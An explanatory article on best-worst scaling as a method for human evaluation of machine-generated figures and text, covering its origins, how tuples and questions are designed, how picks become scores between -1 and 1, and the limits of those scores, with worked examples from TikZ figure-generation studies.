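# Best-worst scaling for human evaluation of generated outputs: tuples, scores and annotator agreement

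## What is best-worst scaling, and why is it used to judge generated outputs?

Best-worst scaling (BWS) is a way of collecting human judgments. A person looks at a small set of items, usually four, and picks the one that has the most of some property and the one that has the least. Marketing researchers have used the method to learn which product features matter to buyers, and computational linguists have used it to measure how positive or negative a word sounds. More recently, AI researchers have used it to compare the summaries and figures that their models generate.

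*DeTikZify* (2024) gives a typical example of best-worst scaling. It introduced a model that takes a picture or hand-drawn sketch of a scientific figure and writes code to redraw it in TikZ, a language for drawing figures inside LaTeX documents. To judge the results, the researchers showed people a human-made figure with four machine-made attempts at it. For each figure, people answered only which attempt looked most like the original and which looked least like it.

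The annotators are the people who answer the questions. The prompt is the sketch or picture given to the model (in other studies, a written caption), and the output is the figure the model produces. A system is a model, or a model with fixed settings. *DeTikZify* compared two models, its own and OpenAI's GPT-4V, and ran each in two ways, either stopping once the code produced a figure or continuing to try to improve it. That makes four systems and so four outputs per prompt. The human-made figure is the reference. The four outputs that an annotator sees together form a tuple, here a 4-tuple. Each choice of a best or worst item is a pick, so every BWS question yields two picks.

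An output's BWS score is the share of its appearances in which annotators picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. The score runs from -1 to 1.

"Best" and "worst" mark the two ends of some scale. In their 2015 textbook *Best-Worst Scaling*, Louviere, Flynn and Marley point out that one could equally ask for the tallest and shortest person in a group. They also warn that the worst option in a set need not be unacceptable. An annotator still has to name one figure as least similar when all four are excellent, and one as most similar when all four are terrible.

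### Why automatic metrics are not enough

Asking people to judge outputs is slow and expensive. An automatic similarity metric, a program that scores an output by comparing it with a reference, is much cheaper, but its score can rise even when the output has not improved.

In *AutomaTikZ*, Belouadi, Lauscher and Eger (2023) compared systems that draw TikZ figures from captions. One of their metrics was CLIPScore, which uses a neural network to estimate how well an image matches a text. GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored up to 2.1 points higher on it than the researchers' own models, but noticeably worse on most other metrics. Both models tended to write the caption into the image, and CLIPScore is high for images that contain the caption's words.

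Human annotators were only somewhat harder to mislead. When four experts judged GPT-4 and two of the researchers' models with BWS, GPT-4's most common score was the lowest of the three, but its mean score was slightly higher than the other two. In 75% of the cases where annotators picked GPT-4's figure as best, it contained more text copied from the caption than the figure they picked as worst.

Metrics can also differ from human judgment when nobody is gaming them. *DeTikZify* compared four image-similarity metrics with BWS scores using Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rankings that runs from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The correlations were only 0.22 to 0.44 for individual figures. They were much higher for whole systems, reaching 0.95 for the best metric, DreamSim, though with so few systems that number is easy to overrate. So a metric may be good enough to tell which system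 is better on average but still be a poor guide to which of two figures is better.

In the same study, the metrics and the annotators disagreed more sharply about the runs that stopped at the first working figure. The metrics ranked the researchers' model above GPT-4V, while the annotators preferred GPT-4V. But the two evaluations used different figures. The automatic one used 1,000 items from the researchers' own dataset, and the human one used 100 items from TeX Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where people post minimal examples. The researchers suggest that GPT-4V is especially good at that kind of figure. If so, part of the reversal comes from the choice of test items and is little evidence about the metrics.

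Similarity metrics miss some qualities of generated outputs. *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization* (2026) concerns SVG, a web format that stores an image as code, and notes that the usual metrics mostly compare pixels and don't measure whether the code is useful in practice. Text metrics have a similar problem. ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), one baseline picked the sentence with the best ROUGE score from each news article. It came close to a neural summarizer on single-word overlap (29.8 against 31.3), but readers who saw only the summaries could answer 15.7% of factual questions from the baseline's sentences and 30.9% from the neural system's.

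Many researchers now also use language models as a substitute for human annotators. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share that used AI judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the AI judges against people. Where researchers did check, the AI judges agreed with people about overall quality but much less on narrower criteria such as fluency. Both metrics and AI judges have to match human judgments, so it matters how researchers collect those judgments.

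### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

The most familiar way to collect human judgments is an absolute rating, such as "How similar is this figure to the reference, from 1 to 5?" In *Scientific Graphics Program Synthesis via Dual Self-Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2026), six annotators did this for 300 figures, scoring each of four anonymous outputs from 1 to 5 for visual fidelity, structural correctness and code quality. They also picked the best of the four. *TikZilla* (2026) also used a numbered scale, where 1 meant that the code had failed to compile, so the researchers could assign that score automatically.

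Ratings are quick to give and easy to average. Their faults are well known, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, collect the main ones:

- Annotators differ in how they use the numbers. Asked how positive the word "good" is on a scale from 1 to 9, one person says 7 and another says 8, and they may well mean the same thing by it.
- The same annotator drifts over time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers rate 180 words and phrases twice, with anything from a few minutes to a few days in between. In 37% of cases the worker gave a different rating the second time, and when that happened the two ratings lay 1.27 points apart on average, on a nine-point scale. Longer gaps produced more inconsistency.
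- Annotators crowd into one part of the scale, often the middle.
- The steps are fixed. An annotator who thinks a figure lies between a 3 and a 4 has nowhere to put it, and a scale with many more steps may overwhelm people and make them less consistent.

Differences between annotators matter least when everyone rates everything, because a harsh annotator then lowers all systems' scores alike. They matter more when different people rate different systems. In *TikZilla*, for example, the nine annotators worked in two groups, and scores from two groups are comparable only if both use the scale in the same way.

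Crowding is probably the more serious problem for generated outputs. Cohen (2003), in *Maximum Difference Scaling*, reports that when market research surveys ask people how important various desirable features are, the average ratings bunch together near the top, at least in the United States. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, attribute this to the lack of trade-offs, since respondents can call everything important. Likewise, an annotator can give four decent figures a 4 each, and then the comparison between systems rests on very small differences. Cohen adds that response styles differ between countries, which complicates studies that recruit annotators from several countries.

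*RankME* (2018) observed that human judgment was the main criterion for evaluating language generation, but that researchers had made little effort to make it more reliable. It proposed a hybrid method in which annotators place outputs on a continuous scale relative to one another.

In pairwise comparison, annotators answer a question such as "Which of these two figures is more like the reference?" instead of giving numerical scores. This prevents them from using a scale differently from one another or crowding their scores into one part of it. In *VFIG* (2026), annotators saw a true figure and two SVG reconstructions of it from randomly chosen models, and the researchers turned the answers into a ranking with Elo, the rating system from chess. *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization* had professional SVG practitioners compare two outputs in the same way and allowed ties.

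Comparing every pair takes many questions, because N items form N(N-1)/2 distinct pairs. Louviere, Lings and colleagues note that the 6 items in one of their studies would make 15 pairs, which is manageable, but the 72 items in the other would make 2,556, which is not. (Cohen's figure of 380 pairs for 20 items counts each pair in both orders, so there are 190 distinct pairs.) The 3,207 words and phrases in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment would make more than five million pairs.

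Best-worst scaling still has annotators compare outputs, but it takes fewer questions than asking about every pair. Suppose an annotator sees outputs A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst. Then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. This settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. Kiritchenko and Mohammad needed 6,414 different 4-tuples to cover their whole list, and with the same total number of annotations they got more reliable scores than they did from ratings. However, annotators must weigh four items at once, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not try to measure how much harder that is.

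The five-million figure does not apply to generated outputs, because each output is compared only with others for the same prompt. The number of pairs therefore grows with the square of the number of systems, but only in proportion to the number of prompts. With four systems and 100 prompts, comparing every pair takes 600 questions, six times the 100 needed with 4-tuples. Researchers can also reduce the number of questions by leaving pairs out. *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization* compared its own system with each of seven others, which takes seven pairings instead of the 28 needed for all eight systems, but gives no direct comparisons among the other seven.

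### Where the method came from

Jordan Louviere came up with best-worst scaling (BWS) in 1987 at the University of Alberta. He worked in choice modelling, which studies what people's choices reveal about how much they value things. According to his textbook with Flynn and Marley, he wondered what one could learn by asking people for the worst option in a set as well as the best. Asking for the worst option was attractive because it gives more information about unpopular options. If a person never picks either of two items as best, their best picks don't show which of the two they like less.

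Other sources give later dates. Kiritchenko and Mohammad credit a 1991 work by Louviere in their comparison with rating scales, but their earlier paper, *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling* (2016), cites a 1990 working paper by Louviere and George Woodworth. Louviere, Lings and colleagues say that Finn and Louviere introduced the method in 1992, in an article about public concern over food safety. These dates are compatible if the idea dates from 1987, the first write-ups from 1990 and 1991, and the first journal article from 1992. Marley had proposed a precursor in 1968, a mathematical model of "superior" and "inferior" choices, but did not see its use for surveys.

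Academic marketing reviewers rejected every paper on the method that Louviere and his collaborators submitted in the 1990s. Practitioners were more receptive. Steven Cohen presented it to market researchers in the early 2000s under the name Maximum Difference Scaling, or MaxDiff, and in *Renewing market segmentation* he recommended it for international surveys because it is "scale-free". Sawtooth Software soon sold a program for running MaxDiff surveys, and the industry kept the name. The name is slightly misleading because, strictly, the MaxDiff model is one theory of how people answer, in which they compare every pair in the set and pick the two items that lie furthest apart. People can answer a BWS question in other ways, for instance by finding the best item first and then looking for the worst.

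Language researchers began using BWS in the 2010s. Jurgens, Mohammad and colleagues (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 2*, used it to measure how similar the relations between pairs of words are, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad used it to score words from tweets and general English for sentiment. Researchers later applied it to machine-written text. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* reports a BWS study in which participants saw two summaries at a time and chose the better and the worse. Picking the worse of two adds no information, so this early study was pairwise comparison with BWS scoring. A later version of the work, *What is this Article about?* (2019), describes questions with three summaries, where the worst pick does add information.

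Belouadi and colleagues used full 4-tuples to evaluate generated figures in 2023, *DeTikZify* followed in 2024, and *TikZero* (2025) applied the same design to 100 test items and four systems. In all three studies the systems wrote TikZ code, but the annotators compared the drawings that the code produced, so a high BWS score there means that a figure looked right. Annotators would have to examine the code itself to judge whether a person could read or edit it.

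## How are the tuples built, and what is the annotator asked?

Before annotation starts, researchers running a BWS study decide which items to show together and what to ask about them. Both decisions limit what the scores can mean.

### How much two picks reveal

In the example of A, B, C and D, two picks settle five of the six pairs. In a tuple of n items, the best pick puts one item above the n − 1 others, and the worst pick puts one item below the n − 1 others. Both counts include the pair made up of the best and worst items, so the two picks settle 2(n − 1) − 1 = 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The pairs left open are those among the items picked as neither best nor worst.

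| Items in the tuple | Pairs in the tuple | Pairs settled | Pairs left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 13 | 15 |

With three items, the best and worst picks give a complete ranking. Each item after the third adds two pairs whose order the picks determine and a growing number whose order they don't.

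The number of settled pairs per item shown keeps rising with tuple size, from 1 for three items to 1.25 for four, 1.4 for five and 1.5 for six, so this arithmetic alone doesn't make four the best size. But each added item brings a smaller gain and gives the annotator more to compare. *Discrete choice experiments*, a methods primer for communication researchers, notes that picking only the best and worst is less demanding than ranking every item in a set. The annotator still has to look at every item to find them, though, and for generated figures that means checking each one against a reference.

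Four items per tuple is mostly a convention, though there are sensible arithmetic reasons for it. There is little direct evidence on tuple size. Kiritchenko and Mohammad varied the number of different tuples but always used four items, so their experiment doesn't show whether three or five would have worked better. *Does the relative importance of the OxCAP-MH's capability items differ*, a study of a mental-health questionnaire, showed each participant 16 sets of six items. The researchers based this design on earlier recommendations and settled it in a pilot.

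### The pool design

When researchers want to place many items on one scale, they put all the items into a single pool and draw overlapping tuples from it. This is the pool design. Kiritchenko and Mohammad set out a procedure for it in 2016. They sampled sets of four terms at random, subject to four rules:

- No two tuples contain the same four terms.
- No term appears twice in one tuple.
- Each term appears in about the same number of tuples.
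- Each pair of terms appears together in about the same number of tuples.

The recommended number of tuples is roughly 1.5N to 2N for N items. Since each 4-tuple contains four items, each item appears on average in six tuples if there are 1.5N tuples and in eight if there are 2N.

The fourth rule has a slightly odd meaning when the pool is large, because almost all pairs of terms never appear in the same tuple. The 6,414 tuples for their 3,207 terms contain 38,484 pairs, less than 1% of the five million possible. The other pairs can be compared only through chains, in which one annotator prefers A to B in one tuple and another prefers B to C elsewhere. Survey designers call this property connectivity. *Most Important Factors for Deciding Rehabilitation Provision for Severe Stroke Survivors*, the protocol for a BWS survey with 23 factors, lists it as a design criterion alongside equal appearances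 and equal use of each position on the screen.

Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, used a stricter version to score how angry, afraid, joyful or sad the writers of 7,097 tweets sounded. They again drew 2N tuples with each tweet in eight of them, but no two tweets could appear together more than once, a method they call random maximum-diversity selection. Each tweet therefore appears with 24 different tweets, three in each tuple, which is the most that eight appearances allow.

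The variety matters because an item's BWS score depends on the items it is compared with. A mildly angry tweet is likely to be picked as the angriest if the other three in its tuple are calm. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez say that, ideally, the most intense of the other items should vary from tuple to tuple across the whole range of intensity, and so should the least intense. They mix the items at random because the intensities aren't known before annotation.

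A more systematic alternative is the balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of items appears together equally often and at least once. The number of tuples required grows quickly with the size of the pool. For the anger set of 1,701 tweets, covering every pair once would take at least 240,975 tuples, whereas the researchers needed 3,402. Small pools can have too few distinct pairs. If each item must appear with 24 different others, the pool needs at least 25 items. With exactly 25, the 50 tuples contain 300 pairs, which is every possible pair once. Someone comparing ten sampled images for a single prompt would have to repeat some pairs or use fewer tuples.

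Researchers also choose how many people answer each question. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad held the total number of annotations fixed, 1N, 1.5N and 2N tuples gave about equally reliable scores, so adding tuples and adding annotators per tuple are interchangeable, at least for words. They had ten people answer each question, while Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez had three.

No annotator has to see every item, because the goal is one scale for the items, not one for each person. Market researchers often want a scale for each person, and Chrzan and Peitz (2019), in *Best-Worst Scaling with many items*, warn that long item lists can then tire respondents and perhaps lower the quality of their answers.

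### The system design

In the TikZ studies from the previous section, annotators saw one tuple per prompt, made up of one output from each system. For 100 prompts and four systems, this system design needs 100 tuples, while a pool design would need 600 to 800 to cover the same 400 outputs.

The table compares the word and tweet studies with two TikZ studies, the one by Belouadi and colleagues, which had four complete sets of answers, and *TikZero*, which had six. A judgment here is one annotator's answer to a question that included the item.

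| Items | Design | Different 4-tuples | Annotators per tuple | Judgments per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,207 words and phrases | Pool | 6,414 | 10 | 80 |
| 1,701 tweets (anger) | Pool | 3,402 | 3 | 24 |
| 400 figures, 2023 | System | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 figures, 2025 | System | 100 | 6 | 6 |

Four or six judgments give little information about a single output. But researchers usually want to compare systems, and each system receives 400 or 600 judgments over the 100 prompts.

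The researchers can't compare scores across prompts with this design, because annotators never compare a figure for prompt 12 with one for prompt 13, either directly or through a chain of other figures. Annotators also choose exactly one best and one worst figure each time, so the four scores for a prompt add up to zero however good or bad the figures are. A score of 0.5 means that a figure did well against the other three for its prompt. The researchers can't use such scores to rank all 400 figures or to find the prompts that every system handles badly. A pool design allows both, because its tuples mix outputs from different prompts.

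Mixing outputs from different prompts in one tuple only helps if the question makes sense across prompts. It does for some properties, such as praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used BWS to grade how intensely sentences from chatbot responses praise the user, and people can compare two compliments without knowing which question led to each. Similarity to a caption is harder to compare, because a mixed tuple would show four figures with four different captions, and the annotator would have to decide which figure fits its own caption best.

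Annotators may be unable to compare dissimilar items for humor. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Punchline*, argue that people judge memes reliably only against others built on the same template image, and they train their model of human preferences on comparisons within those groups. This is partly a starting assumption, but it is plausible, and if it holds, drawing tuples from a pool of memes with different templates would be a poor idea.

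In a system design the number of systems normally fixes the tuple size. *Draw with Thought* (2025), for instance, had twelve experts judge redrawn diagrams in 3-tuples. With more systems than places in the tuple, researchers can rotate them. *Perceived Situational Appropriateness as a Predictor of Consumers' Food and Beverage Choices* shows how this works on a small scale, with four fruits in sets of three:

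1. Passionfruit, bananas, lychees
2. Bananas, lychees, oranges
3. Lychees, oranges, passionfruit
4. Oranges, passionfruit, bananas

Each fruit appears three times, and each pair appears together twice. In the order listed, each fruit also takes each of the three positions once. Five systems could be arranged in 4-tuples in the same way, with each system left out of one of the five tuples.

Some researchers include a human-made figure in the tuple, as Belouadi and colleagues did when annotators judged figures against captions. This shows how far the systems still are from human work, but it gives less information about how the systems compare with each other. If annotators always pick the human figure as best, that pick only confirms that people draw better than the three systems, and the worst pick settles two of the three pairs of systems.

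### Wording the question

A good BWS question names one property and asks which item has the most of it and which has the least. Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked annotators for the term with the most positive sentiment "(or least amount of negative sentiment)", and then for the reverse. The words in parentheses cover tuples in which all four terms are negative, where an annotator might otherwise reasonably object that none of them is the most positive.

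"Which figure is best?" is a weaker question because one annotator may care about accuracy and another about looks. *Scientific Graphics Program Synthesis via Dual Self-Consistency Reinforcement Learning* asked for an overall best, but it also collected separate ratings for fidelity, structure and code, which let readers see where the preference might come from. *Discrete choice experiments* advises researchers to pretest the question to check that it is clear and distinct and that participants can answer it. The same tuples can be used for several questions.

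Belouadi and colleagues asked about two properties in separate tasks. Annotators compared the figures with the caption in one task and with the human-made figure in the other. Because the human-made figure was the reference in the second task, the researchers replaced it in the tuple with the output of a model that had received that figure as input. A system's scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable, since each score depends on the other entries in the tuples, which differed between the tasks.

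*TikZero* used the same four systems in both tasks, which makes the two sets of scores easier to compare. Their Spearman's rho was 0.62 for individual figures, so the two standards overlap considerably, but the choice between them changes the result. An image shows the layout, color and labels, while a caption may not specify most of these, so a figure can match the caption without looking anything like the original.

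The standard annotators judge against can also differ from the system's input. In *DeTikZify*, some inputs were hand-drawn sketches, but annotators still compared the outputs with the finished reference figure. This tests whether a system produced the figure the sketch was meant to show, which seems closer to real use than testing whether it copied the sketch faithfully.

### Blinding, order and check questions

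Annotators should not know which system made which output. *Scientific Graphics Program Synthesis via Dual Self-Consistency Reinforcement Learning* presented its four candidates anonymously and in random order. An annotator who has seen enough examples could still identify a system by its recurring traits, such as GPT-4's tendency to write the caption into the figure.

Order matters because people may favor a position on the screen. Campbell and Erdem (2014), in *Position bias in best-worst scaling surveys*, studied this with a survey of UK consumers' trust in sources of information about nanotechnology in food. They recommend adding a separate term for each position to the statistical model. Researchers who score items only by counting picks can shuffle instead. In *TikZero*, each annotator saw the tuples, and the items within each tuple, in random order. Annotators may still prefer the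 top-left figure, but shuffling the items spreads the benefit over all systems. Shuffling the tuples keeps the same prompts from always falling at the end of the session, when annotators are tired.

Check questions catch people who answer carelessly. Kiritchenko and Mohammad answered about 5% of the questions themselves, mixed these in with the rest, and discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of them right. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez used the same thresholds and told annotators immediately when they got a check question wrong. To remove bad annotators without imposing their own opinion on the good ones, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez accepted more than one answer where two items were close. *Valence without meaning*, a study of how positive or negative invented words sound, removed 27 of its 194 participants for failing its checks.

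Such checks do little about annotators who try hard but lack the background knowledge. Belouadi and colleagues first tried crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with ten answers per tuple. The workers' results correlated with the experts' at less than 0.1, and the workers agreed poorly with one another. The researchers stopped using them, and both *DeTikZify* and *TikZero* relied on experts from the start. Crowdworkers did well at judging the sentiment of words, so the problem is probably the material. It is hard to judge whether a figure matches a caption about Wasserstein optimal transport if you don't know what that is.

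### Near-identical outputs and outputs that failed

A BWS question normally offers no tie, so an annotator who sees no difference between two outputs has to guess. Kiritchenko and Mohammad expect guesses to cancel out, since people forced to choose between two equally positive words should pick each about half the time. They also measured how close two words can be before this happens. For every pair that met in a tuple, they calculated the share of the answers that put the higher-scoring word first. The share passed 90% once the scores differed by about 0.4, and it was reliably above chance from a difference of only 0.07 to 0.09. (The scores and the answers come from the same annotations, so the true agreement may be a little lower.)

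Guesses cancel out less well when there are few annotators. Suppose two figures are equally good and clearly better than the other two, and six annotators each choose between them at random. The annotators will split three to three only 31% of the time, and 22% of the time the split will be five to one or six to none. A five-to-one split gives the two figures scores of 0.83 and 0.17, so on a single prompt one can look clearly better than the other. Over 100 prompts the luck mostly evens out between systems, which is another reason to rely on system scores rather than individual ones in a small study.

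Failed outputs are a bigger problem for code than for images, because a program that doesn't compile draws nothing. According to *TikZilla* (2026), GPT-5 still often wrote TikZ code that failed to compile for complex scientific figures, for instance because it left out a library import or used a command that doesn't exist. Researchers need a rule for such cases before annotation begins.

One rule is to drop any prompt on which any system failed. *Scientific Graphics Program Synthesis via Dual Self-Consistency Reinforcement Learning* kept only examples where all four systems produced compilable output. Every tuple is then complete, but the test shrinks and probably gets easier. If each of four systems failed independently on 10% of prompts, only 66% would remain. The rule also favors the least reliable system, since annotators never see its failures.

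Another way to handle failed outputs is to let the system try again. Belouadi and colleagues had their own models resume from just before the faulty line, or from further up if the error came back. Their models needed about 1.2 attempts per caption, GPT-4 needed 1.15 and Claude 2 needed 1.76. This keeps all prompts in the test, but annotators see only the successful outputs, so researchers have to report the number of attempts separately, as this study did.

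Researchers could also show the failure as an empty frame. Annotators would nearly always pick it as worst, which is fair to the systems that worked. But if a tuple has two empty frames, the choice of worst between them is random. The other empty frame then scores the same on that question as the weaker of the two working outputs, because neither was picked as best or worst.

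## How do the picks become scores between -1 and 1?

Once the annotators have answered, the rest is counting. For each output, researchers compute

score = (number of best picks − number of worst picks) / number of showings

Every annotator's answer to a question that includes the output counts as one showing.

*DeTikZify*, Belouadi and colleagues, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad all cite Orme's *MaxDiff Analysis* (2009) for this formula. Bryan Orme, of Sawtooth Software, did not claim to have invented it. Market researchers already reported how often people picked an item as best and as worst, as percentages, and subtracting the second from the first was a simple way to combine them. Orme wanted scores for one respondent that a computer could calculate during the interview, so the showings in that paper are several questions answered by one person. In the figure studies, they are one question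 answered by several people. The arithmetic is the same, but the figure scores describe how far a group agrees rather than one person's taste.

(*TikZero* words the subtraction the wrong way round, taking the best share away from the worst share, which would give the best figures negative scores. This must be a slip, because the model that annotators favored has the highest score in the results.)

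An output scores 1 only if every annotator who saw it picked it as best, and -1 only if every one of them picked it as worst. A score of zero can come from different results. For an item shown four times, Orme lists three: no picks, one best and one worst, or two of each. An output that nobody picked therefore gets the same score as one that half the annotators picked as best and half as worst. Publishing the shares of best and worst picks separately lets readers tell these cases apart. Sawtooth Software's program does this, according to the company's *The MaxDiff System Technical Paper* (2020).

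### One prompt, then several

Suppose six annotators judge outputs A, B, C and D, which four systems made for the same prompt.

| Output | Best picks | Worst picks | Neither | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0/6 = 0 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 2 | -4/6 = -0.67 |

Half the annotators picked A as best and none picked it as worst. C scores zero because one annotator picked it as best and another picked it as worst.

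A system's score is the mean of its output scores over all prompts. The next table adds two more invented prompts, also with six annotators each, and the letters now stand for systems.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | -0.67 |
| 2 | -0.17 | 0.67 | -0.33 | -0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | -0.83 |
| System score | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 | -0.56 |

B comes out ahead, although A beat it on two of the three prompts, because B won the second prompt by a wide margin.

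Pooling the picks across prompts gives the same score here as averaging the per-prompt scores. B has 8 best picks and 2 worst picks in 18 showings over the three prompts, so its score is (8 − 2)/18 = 0.33. The two methods can give different results when some prompts have more annotators than others, because pooling gives those prompts more weight and averaging weights every prompt equally.

### Why the scores add up to zero

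The scores in each row of the second table sum to zero, and so do the system scores, apart from rounding. This happens in every study with this design.

Let m annotators answer a question with n items, and let item i receive bᵢ best picks and wᵢ worst picks. Each annotator picks exactly one best item and one worst item, so the bᵢ add up to m, and so do the wᵢ. Each item is shown m times, so its score is (bᵢ − wᵢ)/m, and the scores sum to (m − m)/m = 0.

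A system's score is the average of its scores over the prompts. The system scores sum to zero because the scores for each prompt sum to zero.

The proof assumes only that every system has an output in every tuple and that every annotator makes both picks.

Readers can quickly check published results by adding up the scores. The four system scores in *DeTikZify*, for instance, are -0.32, 0.09, 0.39 and -0.16, which sum to zero. If four such scores have a different sum that rounding can't explain, either there is a mistake or the design was different. The zero sum also means that only three of the four scores are independent, since the other three determine the last.

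In a pool design, the scores of the four items in one tuple need not sum to zero, because each item's score also depends on the other tuples it appears in. Each answer adds one best pick and one worst pick to the total, so if all items are shown equally often, the average score over the whole pool is zero.

So zero marks the average of the pool, not a neutral point. A list made up entirely of cheerful words would also average zero, and the less cheerful ones would get negative scores, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean negative sentiment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad sorted terms by sign for one analysis, but they also required each term's rating to fall on the same side, and their rating scale had a labeled neutral point. In a companion paper, *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2016), they kept only words that scored at least 0.3 or at most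 -0.3, a cutoff they call "somewhat arbitrary".

### A score is a position among rivals

A system's score can rise without its output improving. Suppose D in the first prompt were replaced with a figure so broken that all six annotators picked it as worst, while their other opinions stayed the same. A would keep its 0.50, but B and C would each lose their one worst pick, so B would rise from 0.17 to 0.33 and C from 0 to 0.17. The new figure would score -1, which is 0.33 below D's score and equal to the combined gain of B and C.

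A strong rival has the opposite effect. If D is replaced by a human-made figure that all six annotators pick as best, none of the other three can score above zero, however good they are. This is one reason to be careful with the caption task of Belouadi and colleagues, where the tuples included the human figure.

Changing a rival can even reverse the order of the others. Suppose that six annotators judge X, Y, Z and D, and that X is the kind of figure people either love or hate:

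| Output | Best picks | Worst picks | Score | Score if a broken figure replaces D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| D or its replacement | 0 | 2 | -0.33 | -1 |

With D in the tuple, X scores lower than Y and Z. With the broken figure in D's place, X scores higher than both, though no annotator has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Every annotator now picks the broken figure as worst, so those who dislike X can no longer show it. I made the numbers extreme to get a clear reversal, and real systems are usually less divisive.

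The scores also don't measure whether the outputs are good. *Introduction to Best Worst Scaling approaches*, a set of University of Aberdeen lecture slides (2015), gives the example of a BWS study of dictators, where a positive score wouldn't mean that people like the dictator.

Ordinary BWS scores center on zero for each set of items, so they can't show whether one set is better than another. Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tested a remedy that Louviere had suggested. People first judged 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs, and Orme split the features into the twelve most important and the twelve least important. A week later, new groups of people each judged only one half. After each question, which showed four features, Orme also asked whether all, some or none of them were important. People who saw the top half answered "all" 44% of the time, against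 16% for the bottom half. Scores that used these answers put all twelve top features above all twelve bottom ones, and the extra question took about three seconds.

Researchers evaluating generated figures could likewise ask annotators whether all, some or none of the four are good enough to use. But annotators differ in how easily they call something good enough, and Sawtooth Software warns that this brings back much the same bias that BWS was meant to remove. Orme calls the resulting scores "anchored" rather than absolute, partly for this reason.

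A large gap between two scores means that annotators agreed about the order, but the difference between the outputs may be small. If four figures differ only in the placement of one label, and all six annotators pick the same best and worst, those two score 1 and -1, just as a perfect figure and a blank frame would. *TikZero* gives this as the likely reason why some gaps between its systems looked wider in the human scores than in an automatic metric.

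For the same reasons, researchers can't compare scores from studies that tested different sets of systems. GPT-4o scored 0.40 for caption similarity in *TikZero*, and the best system in *DeTikZify* scored 0.39. These close scores are no evidence that the two are equally good, because they were compared with different systems on different prompts, and the annotators answered different questions. To add a new system to an old comparison, researchers have to put its outputs into new tuples with the old outputs and collect new picks.

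Even within one study, counting ignores how good the other items in each tuple were. This matters little in a system design, where the same systems are compared on every prompt. In a pool design, some items may face stronger items in their tuples than others do, but a statistical model can correct for this.

### Few values per output, and why papers plot distributions

With six annotators, an output's best picks minus its worst picks is a whole number from -6 to 6. Dividing by six gives 13 possible scores, about 0.17 apart. In general, an output shown m times has 2m + 1 possible scores.

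| Showings | Possible scores | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.125 |
| 80 | 161 | 0.0125 |
| 600 | 1,201 | 0.0017 |

The step between possible scores is always 1 divided by the number of showings. The last row is a system score over 100 prompts with six annotators each. With that many showings, system scores are nearly continuous, even though the scores of single outputs are coarse.

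One annotator can therefore change an output's score substantially. In the first example, if the person who picked C as best and B as worst had picked the reverse, B would have risen from 0.17 to 0.50, tying with A, and C would have fallen from 0 to -0.33. Ties are common because there are so few possible scores. When Orme calculated separate scores for each of 287 survey respondents, who saw each item about four times, 22% of them had a tie for their favorite item.

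A system score doesn't show how the output scores are spread. A system that scores 0 on every prompt has the same mean as one that scores 1 on half the prompts and -1 on the other half, but users would have very different experiences with them. The TikZ studies therefore plot the distribution of output scores as well as giving the mean. In Belouadi and colleagues' plots of similarity to the human-made figure, the scores of their own three models form roughly bell-shaped curves, with the mean close to the most common score. GPT-4's scores are spread almost evenly across the range, so its mean describes a typical GPT-4 figure poorly.

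The curves in these plots are kernel density estimates, which are smoothed histograms. Smoothing suits quantities that can take any value, but these scores can take only nine or thirteen values. The position of a peak depends partly on how much smoothing the researchers chose, so small differences between peaks mean little. A bar for each possible score would show the same data less ambiguously.

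### Rescaling to 0–1

Some researchers convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this to compare BWS scores with ratings. The conversion keeps the order of the items and their correlations with other measures, but it halves the differences between scores. The midpoint moves from 0 to 0.5, and the four scores for a prompt add up to 2.

The rescaled score is the average share of its rivals that an output beat, counting any pair the picks leave open as half a win. An output picked as best beats all its rivals, one picked as worst beats none, and one picked as neither beats the worst and loses to the best. In the first example, A's 0.50 becomes 0.75, so A beat three quarters of its rivals on average. This does not mean that A is 75% correct, because the score is still relative to the outputs A was compared with.

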